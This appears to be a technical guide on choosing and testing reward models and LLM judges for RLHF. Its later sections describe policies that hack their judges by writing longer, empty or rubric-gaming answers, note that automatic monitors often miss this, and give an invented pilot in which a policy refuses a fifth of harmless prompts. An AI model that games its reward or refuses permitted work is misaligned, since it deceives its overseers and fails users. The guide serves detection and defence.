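An overall correlation between score and length isn't enough to show bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers sometimes score higher because they contain more information.

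Two tests of tone matter for factual prompts. The first adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer. This lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average in Fein and colleagues' tests. A policy trained against such a judge would learn to sound certain. The second test puts a wrong suggestion in the user's message and checks whether the judge prefers the answer that agrees with it. The table covers only questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion.

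| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-V2 | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Ai2's Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, an older model | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Skywork-V2 had the highest average score on RewardBench 2, but a user's mistaken hint changed its verdict on almost a third of the questions it could answer.

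### Preference for a family's own answers

A judge may overrate answers from its own model family, which matters when the policy belongs to that family. The team can measure this by comparing how different judges rank the same answers, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does with medical answers. If a candidate ranks the policy's answers 2.1 on average and outside judges rank them 2.8, the candidate places them 0.7 of a rank too high. Counting how often the candidate picks those answers can't measure the bias, because they may really be better.

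Every judge in the study ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to favor their own style of writing whether or not the answers are labeled.

Other models show less self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. A team therefore has to test the judge and policy it plans to pair.

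For judges that use a rubric, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more direct measure. It counts how often the judge passes an answer on criteria that the answer fails according to a trusted reference. If the rate is 10% for other models' answers and 20% for the policy's, the judge is giving the policy more undeserved credit than it gives the other models.

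### Small rewordings

A judge should give the same verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *reWordBench* (2025) applied paraphrases and other harmless changes to RewardBench items and measured the drop in ranking accuracy. Scalar and generative models, large and small, lost similar amounts of accuracy. Some changes moved the scores a lot without affecting the ranking, which could still make PPO or GRPO unstable. For a scalar model, the team should therefore record both how often the verdict changes and how far the scores move.

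An LLM judge may also change its verdict when it sees exactly the same input twice. The useful figure is

excess flips = flips after rewording − flips on an identical rerun

If a judge changes 9% of its verdicts after a paraphrase and 5% when rerun with no changes, the wording accounts for about 4 percentage points. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) estimates that it takes about 185 items to detect a rate 5 points above a rerun rate of 5%.

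### Social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a better benchmark score doesn't reliably mean less social bias. One of their tests used StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts with possible continuations. In each of the 2,123 pairs of continuations, one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. A judge with no preference for either kind would choose each kind about half the time.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a predecessor of Skywork-V2, chose the stereotype in about 64% of the gender pairs and 58% of those about professions, but in 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. Because these leanings cancel out, the model looks neutral overall, and the published figures imply that it chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred its opposite.

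Models with higher RewardBench scores were better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). The negative correlation for gender mentioned earlier mostly reflects the mix of models in the sample. Eleven of the 24 models were policies trained with DPO, which had little gender bias whatever their benchmark score. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero. A high score is therefore not evidence that a judge has more or less gender bias.

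Even two tests of the same bias can give different results. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" on WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models the researchers studied closely.

A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B-reward, the least stereotyped of the five, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. This preference reversed when the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, so a team should run such tests in its own prompt format. In the simplest version, the team swaps names and pronouns in its own pairs and reports the changed verdicts separately for each group.

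### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model or LLM judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this spurious correctness. In the paper's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A is sympathetic and gives advice in a bulleted list. Answer B is a clinical paragraph about anxiety that tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers A, but it does so because of the bullet points. A policy trained against this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

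To measure the problem, the researchers compare each explanation with a reference explanation for the same pair:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a wrong reason / all correct verdicts

They tested two judges that look equally good by ordinary accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 pairs | Spurious correctness | Right verdict and right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
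| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |

They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. Rewards rose in both runs. The policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

Across the judges used for training, the policy's final average correlated at 0.92 with the share of right verdicts reached for the right reason, but at only 0.38 with accuracy. Much of this difference seems to come from the one collapsed run. For the six judges whose policies have published averages, the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.66. The check on reasons still correlates more strongly with the final average, but six related judges are too few to say by how much.

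In the study, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's explanation matched them. For the RewardBench 2 pairs, it was given the correct verdict and had to justify it. A judge that reasons like Gemini would therefore score well, and Gemini itself had the lowest spurious rate, at 1.7%.

The researchers compared Gemini's decisions with people's on 53 explanations, all from Qwen3-14B, and report an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of sound explanations that a grader approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. It doesn't correct for chance, so a grader that approved every explanation would score about 0.75 if about 60% of them were sound, as Gemini's figures for that dataset suggest. The comparison also didn't test whether the reference explanations were right.

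A team can avoid this circularity by comparing the judge's explanations with the reasons its labellers wrote in step 3. For 100 correct verdicts, someone checks whether the judge's explanation names the point that decided the labellers' choice. Even a matching explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. Scalar models give no explanation, so the length and format tests are the nearest substitute for them.

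Training a judge only on whether its verdicts are right can make its reasons worse. On HelpSteer3 pairs, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its spurious rate from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if both the verdict and the reason were right, it reached 76.3% accuracy and a spurious rate of 29.2%. The policy trained with that judge averaged 61.7, against 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge.

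### How far rubrics and prompts move the scores

A rejected candidate may only need better instructions. *Beyond Rubrics*, the June 2026 paper on evaluation skills, compares ways of instructing Qwen3-8B, a small general model. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a new rubric for every prompt. In another, Qwen3-8B used one fixed skill for each category.

| RewardBench 2 category | Plain prompt | New rubric for each prompt | Fixed skill for the category |
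|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.2 | 50.5 | 64.3 |
| Focus | 74.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Mathematics | 59.0 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Precise instructions | 30.0 | 41.1 | 42.8 |
| Safety | 69.6 | 53.4 | 93.3 |
| Average | 57.0 | 57.0 | 70.5 |

The new rubrics left the average unchanged, but they raised the score on precise instructions by 11 points and lowered the safety score by 16. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubrics, its average fell to 50.6. In failed verdicts, the rubric often missed the point that mattered (34.2%) or was too rigid or poorly aligned with the task (24.1%). One cause is that the model writes the rubric before seeing the answers, so it can't base the rubric on where they differ.

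A skill also has to match its category. Qwen3-8B's factuality score rose to about 59% with a skill written for a different chat benchmark, but fell to about 41% with the skill for focus. One skill for a mixture of categories helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-8B. A team can avoid this problem by sorting its prompts by preference type and giving each type its own instructions.

How the judge applies the rubric matters too. On code preferences, *CriterAlign* (2026) reports 47.5% accuracy when a judge scored each answer separately on every criterion and added up the scores. Comparing the two answers directly on each criterion gave 61.8%, only 1.4 points above a judge with no criteria. People may also write better rubrics than models do. *RubricBench* (2026) found a gap between human-written and self-generated rubrics that extra computation at test time did not close.

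A judge's instructions can overfit like any other part of it, so a team should use separate pairs for improving a prompt and for testing it, as the developers of the skills did.

### A pass-or-fail sheet

The sheet below is a made-up example. A team with 470 labelled pairs is considering replacing its current judge for factuality prompts with an LLM judge. The pass marks are suggestions that a team should adjust to its own risks and fix before seeing any results. The pass mark for reasons comes from the spurious rate of the judge that improved its policy in *R-Align*.

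| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 2 standard errors above the current judge | 85.1% against 80.0%; right on 47 of the 70 disputed pairs, 2.9 standard errors | Pass |
| Agreement with people | Kappa no more than 0.05 below that between two people | 0.70 against 0.74 | Pass |
| Order swap | Flips on at most 10% of pairs | 8% | Pass |
| Wrong answer lengthened | Accuracy falls by at most 5 points | Falls by 11 points | Fail |
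| Right answer lengthened | Accuracy falls by at most 5 points | Rises by 3 points | Pass |
| Correct answer hedged | Accuracy falls by at most 5 points | Falls by 4 points | Pass |
| Wrong hint from the user | Changes at most 10% of correct verdicts | 9% | Pass |
| Policy's own family | Ranks the policy's answers at most 0.2 places above outside judges' ranking | 0.1 places | Pass |
| Paraphrase | At most 5 points more flips than on a rerun | 7% against 4% | Pass |
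| Names and pronouns swapped | At most 2 points more flips than on a rerun, for every group | Highest group 5%, against 4% | Pass |
| Reasons | At most 20 of 100 correct verdicts have a wrong reason | 17 | Pass |

This candidate fails because it can prefer a wrong answer because it is longer, and a policy could easily learn to write such answers. The team could tell the judge to ignore length, but it would have to rerun the whole sheet on fresh pairs, since the new instruction might change the other results.

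## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it will pick the best of several finished answers, but a much poorer guide to the policy it will produce through reinforcement learning.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, the version fine-tuned only on example answers, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (code), IFEval (precise instructions), PopQA (factual recall), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results on the seven tests.

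Of the six RewardBench 2 categories, factuality correlated most strongly with these results. The mathematics score predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval+ especially well, so a team that needs a judge for code, which RewardBench 2 doesn't cover, can look at that score. The focus and ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but these two tests also correlated less with the other five.

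The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. They had tried three stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but with these, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. The benchmark is therefore likely to be less informative for a team with a strong policy and easy prompts.

### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, on prompts from the Tulu 3 mixture. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Ai2's DPO version of the model, trained on the same preference data, averages 60.3.

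| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N average | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or on Tulu and Skywork data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
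| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. Among reasonably good reward models of the right lineage, a higher benchmark score did not visibly improve the policy.

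The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-N results, yet they barely improved the policy. One of the models trained on reversed preferences did as well as the best of these three. Among reward models trained on the same combined data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, the one built on Tulu produced a policy that averaged 60.4, compared with 54.5 and 55.8 for the two built on Llama. Malik and colleagues repeated the poor runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

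Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are close in lineage, since both start from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training. Reward models built on a later stage of Tulu worked as well as those built on the same stage as the policy, so an exact match doesn't seem necessary. The prompts also mattered, as the two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data did worse than the nine whose training included Tulu data.

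In the published scores, RewardBench 2 and the policy's final average have a correlation of about 0.72 across all 17 runs. Without the three models trained on reversed preferences, the correlation is about −0.72, because the highest scorers were built on Llama. For best-of-N, the correlation across the same 14 reward models is about 0.65. So the benchmark can identify a terrible reward model for PPO, but picking the highest scorer of these 14 would have given the worst policy. The Llama-based models also took the top three places on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE, so those benchmarks have the same problem.

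### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise teams to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. A team would train a model from its policy's own lineage with the same preference data and method, making sure the data includes prompts like those it will use in PPO.

The evidence for this advice comes from one 8-billion-parameter policy. All 17 reward models share its tokenizer because using a different one in PPO is complicated, so the experiment has no reward models from other families, such as Qwen. It also doesn't include the reverse case, a Tulu-based reward model training a Llama policy, which would show whether matching the reward model to the policy matters or whether the Llama-based reward models work poorly for training in general. Each result comes from the best checkpoint across runs with several settings, so the averages don't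 show whether a policy got worse later in training.

A matching lineage may matter less in DPO, where the reward model only has to choose between answers. In the DPO experiment described next, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family produced one of the better Llama policies.

### Predicting human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested which of PPE's metrics predict what people think of the trained policy. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, each using a different reward model. The original model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer that the reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and one at a random position in its ranking became the rejected answer. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three unmodified Llama models,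 and collected 12,190 votes.

The best policy scored 1216 on the site's scale, compared with 1178 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before the extra training. With a 38-point gap, people would prefer the trained policy in about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced policies that scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the starting model. The researchers had picked popular reward models that did well on the original RewardBench, so a high score there did not guarantee any improvement.

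Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best predictor of the trained policies' scores, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank the benchmark's 20 models had almost no predictive value. Among the correctness tests, mathematics was the best single predictor. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' scores.

The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which its reward model is weak. With nine models, the difference is too small to prove this, but it is a reason to check a candidate's worst category as well as its best.

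With only nine reward models, the true correlation behind the 0.77 could plausibly range from about 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark also had an advantage because its votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers had helped build the two reward models that finished first and second. Because all nine did well on RewardBench, their scores there may have been too close together to predict anything.

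In *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with how PPO policies trained with those models performed on mathematics, code and safety tests. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for the original RewardBench. These figures come from only four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset. The published p-values correspond to 12 data points, presumably four models on three kinds of test. Even if all 12 were independent, the plausible range would be about −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, so the study doesn't establish that one predicts better than the other. The study also found that policies' scores depended less on style when their reward models were harder to mislead with style.

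Other groups have found similarly weak links. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better chat policy. Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.37 between scores on their own benchmark of personal preferences and PPO results, but only 0.03 and 0.14 for two other such benchmarks. Checking the reasons behind a generative judge's verdicts may help, as it did in the runs by Lai and colleagues.

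### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A perfectly accurate reward model is the best choice for best-of-N, but it can still be a poor one for PPO and similar methods, which also depend on the gaps between scores.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these gaps with reward variance. For a given prompt, it is

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

where both averages cover the answers that the policy itself would write. If the policy's usual answers all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero and the policy has little to learn from.

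Suppose a policy can give four answers to a prompt. It writes A, B and C a third of the time each, and almost never writes D, which is gibberish. Both reward models below score answers from 0 to 1.

| Answer | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
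| Reward variance | | 0.0003 | 0.17 |

Reward model 1 ranks every pair correctly, but almost all of its score range lies between the gibberish and the other answers. Reward model 2 wrongly scores gibberish above answer C, which hardly matters because the policy doesn't write gibberish. It also scores A, B and C much further apart. In a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per answer, the first updates with reward model 2 raise true quality 25 times as fast as those with reward model 1.

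The KL penalty adds to the problem. If training runs until the policy stops changing, each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(score / β). With β = 0.05, the policy trained with reward model 1 writes answer A only 47% of the time, while the policy trained with reward model 2 writes it almost every time.

A higher learning rate would speed up training with reward model 1, but would also enlarge the updates on prompts where the score gaps are already wide. GRPO partly avoids this problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which widens small gaps. But this also amplifies noise in the scores. The researchers report that their conclusions held with GRPO too.

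They also prove a general limit. The time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The limit applies however accurate the reward model is.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of an answer. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. The researchers made the sixth by narrowing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with all scores on a common scale.

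| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with narrowed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with narrow gaps between its scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28, probably because of the one model that the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow.

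Accuracy mattered more in longer runs. At first, some of the imperfect reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM's own scores did. With more training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could start to fall. Reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

High reward variance does not guarantee good training results either. In another experiment, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance with every policy, and training with it increased its own rewards the most, but true quality did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies, because reward variance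 depends on which answers a policy tends to generate. This may partly explain the lineage effect in the 17 PPO runs, though those runs did not test it.

A team can estimate reward variance from the local test, in which the policy answers each prompt twice. The estimate is half the average squared gap between the two scores. Before comparing candidates, the team should put all the candidates' scores on a common scale, for instance by dividing each candidate's scores by their standard deviation over one shared set of answers.

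### When credit for mediocre answers stalls training

Accuracy also weights every wrong ranking equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) instead sort errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the reward | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn to give the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
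| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Benign | The answer doesn't become more likely |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign | The answer has almost no influence on the updates |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy moves past it to better answers |

The third error is benign only if the underrated answer isn't the best one available.

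The last error helps because of how a policy gradient update works. In the simplest case, where learning one answer has no effect on the others, the push that each answer gets is

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time, one mediocre answer 20% of the time, and many different bad answers the rest of the time. Their scores are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. The push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. The best answer gets 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre answer gets 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, almost 18 times as much, because the policy writes it more often. The best answer's probability falls at first because the mediocre answer's grows so quickly.

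The policy then gets stuck. Once it writes the mediocre answer 99.9% of the time and the best answer 0.1%, its average score is about 0.8, and the push towards the best answer is only 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay stuck for arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer would score above average, and the policy would move straight towards it.

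The proof assumes a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a language model. The delay may disappear if the mediocre answer resembles the best one, because learning the mediocre answer can make the best one more likely too.

The researchers tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts that each had two constraints a program could check. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well.

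In some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. If a policy almost never meets both constraints, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite work in which starting with partial credit and switching later gave better results. A team that scores code by the share of tests passed, or instructions by the share of constraints met, should check how often its policy already earns full marks.

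### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use this classification to adjust ranking accuracy. Their version forgives errors that are unlikely to do harm:

harm-aware accuracy = share of items where the highest wrong score < max(right score, policy's average score)

Suppose the right answer scores 0.3, the best wrong answer scores 0.4, and the policy's own answers to the prompt average 0.5. This is a miss under ordinary accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy, because the wrong answer scores below the policy's average and training is unlikely to make it more common. To calculate the average, the team has to sample and score some of the policy's answers, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

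If every answer in a test set scores below the policy's average, the measure gives a reward model 100% however it ranks them. The test answers therefore have to be about as good as the policy's own, or the measure will miss too many ranking errors.

The researchers trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They ran every combination three times with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO, and again used ArmoRM as the standard of quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually came closer to the best available gain. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

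Even after the improvement, the accuracy measures predicted the gain in quality only weakly, with rank correlations below 0.4 and some of them negative. ArmoRM, which Skywork's developers suspected of bias, is also an imperfect standard. However, the researchers saw similar trends with a different reward model as the standard and with a GPT model as the judge.

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. A team may therefore improve its forecast more by testing candidates on its own prompts than by changing how it scores a public benchmark.

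## Running a pilot and spotting a policy that exploits its judge

Tests on a fixed set of answers can't fully show how well a judge will work in training, because the policy changes its answers in response to the scores. Almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets, so Gupta and Joshi warn that these rates may understate how often a policy finds errors it can exploit. A pilot is a short training run with extra measurements that lets a team catch such exploitation before starting a full run.

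### The over-optimisation curve

The standard description of over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

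The small reward model's score kept rising. The gold model's score rose with it at first, then peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − γ log d)

where α and γ are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. With α = 1 and γ = 0.2, for example, the best-of-N score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d reaches 5. Optimisation that strong would leave the answers no better than they were at the start, even though their training score had never been higher.

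Larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 preference pairs, the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise it at any given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods.

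How far a team can safely train also depends on how much preference data its reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of preference pairs and K is the KL divergence that the team allows. Ten times as many pairs therefore justify raising K by only about 2.3. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs raises the achievable gain by about 12%. A team can't read its own stopping point off this formula, though. The researchers tested it with best-of-N and a related way of reweighting answers, and Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence for the same gain. The team has to find the peak by measuring it.

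### Setting up the pilot

A pilot mainly needs a second judge that is not used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of 1,000 prompts. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini rose to 72%. On science prompts, the decline was steeper, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

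The gap between two judges' scores means little, since one judge may be stricter. The direction of the curves is more informative, because a constant bias moves a whole curve up or down but can't make one judge's score fall while the other's rises.

A pilot built on this idea could go as follows.

1. Set aside about 300 prompts of each preference type and keep them out of training.
2. Choose a second judge from a different model family than the training judge and the policy. It should not have labelled the training judge's data.
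3. Record the starting policy's scores from both judges, the length of its answers and how often it refuses.
4. Train with the settings planned for the full run. Save a checkpoint every 25 steps and repeat the measurements at every second one.
5. Have people compare answers from several checkpoints with the starting policy's answers, without seeing any scores or knowing which policy wrote which.
6. Keep the checkpoint that people and the second judge rate highest, which may not be the last.

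Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so it is too expensive for scoring every training answer but affordable for checks. A run of 600 steps with 1,024 answers per step needs about 614,000 judgements from the training judge. Checking four preference types at 12 checkpoints needs 14,400 from the second judge. At 20 times the price, these checks increase the total judging cost by a little under half.

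If the training judge uses a rubric, the second judge should also grade without it, to catch faults in the rubric itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the medical run mentioned earlier, which used a strong training judge. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubric, but mostly preferred the untrained policy when grading without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content.

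The pilot has to run long enough for the policy to start exploiting the judge's weaknesses. With a weak training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy peaked on an outside benchmark at step 200. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that settled on mostly empty answers within about 170 steps, one that began to exploit a logic checker at about step 250, and one whose reward diverged from the truth near step 450. Steps differ in size between experiments, but a pilot of 100 steps would probably have missed most of these problems. The collapse into mostly empty answers occurred in only five of ten runs with different random seeds. Three such runs would catch a problem that common about seven times in eight.

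Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a stopping signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, this measure followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of the run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. But since the panel used the rubric here, the signal can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

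### What people should read and count

Human readers can catch what both judges miss, and they don't need to read much. If a policy uses a trick in a share s of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − s)^n

so 59 answers give a 95% chance of seeing a trick that appears in 5% of them. With a rubric, readers should look for three common mistakes by the judge. It may accept an answer that meets only part of a requirement, give credit for something the answer merely implies, or accept the right topic in place of the exact claim. Each accounted for about a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, and the proportions hardly changed between the weak judge and the strong one.

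Automatic monitoring is not yet a good substitute. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested ways to find the step at which exploitation began in six runs. Two fixed monitors, which read the training samples step by step, raised no alarm in three of the runs. General-purpose coding agents often noticed the exploitation but placed its start too early or too late.

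The team should track length and refusals separately for each preference type, because an average across types can hide a failure in one of them. In this invented pilot, each cell gives the values at the start, step 200 and step 400. The second judge's column gives the share of prompts on which that judge prefers the new answer to the starting policy's.

| Preference type | Training judge, 0 to 10 | Second judge | Median words | Harmless prompts refused |
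|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 5.1, 6.4, 7.2 | 50%, 58%, 49% | 180, 230, 410 | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Precise instructions | 5.5, 6.3, 6.8 | 50%, 56%, 61% | 150, 155, 160 | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Safety | 6.0, 7.1, 8.3 | 50%, 57%, 55% | 120, 110, 60 | 4%, 7%, 19% |
| Taste | 5.8, 6.9, 7.4 | 50%, 60%, 62% | 300, 320, 340 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Between steps 200 and 400, the second judge's average score falls by one point, from 57.75% to 56.75%. But its factuality score falls by 9 points, more than two standard errors with 300 prompts, while the answers to factuality prompts nearly double in length. Its safety score hardly changes, although the policy now refuses almost a fifth of harmless requests, which the second judge doesn't seem to penalize. The team could keep training on instructions and taste but should replace or repair the factuality and safety judges.

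Whether a refusal counts as exploitation depends on the request. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs its evaluating judge not to count a correct refusal of a risky request as exploitation. The table above likewise counts only refusals of harmless prompts.

### A study in which the reference judge was fooled

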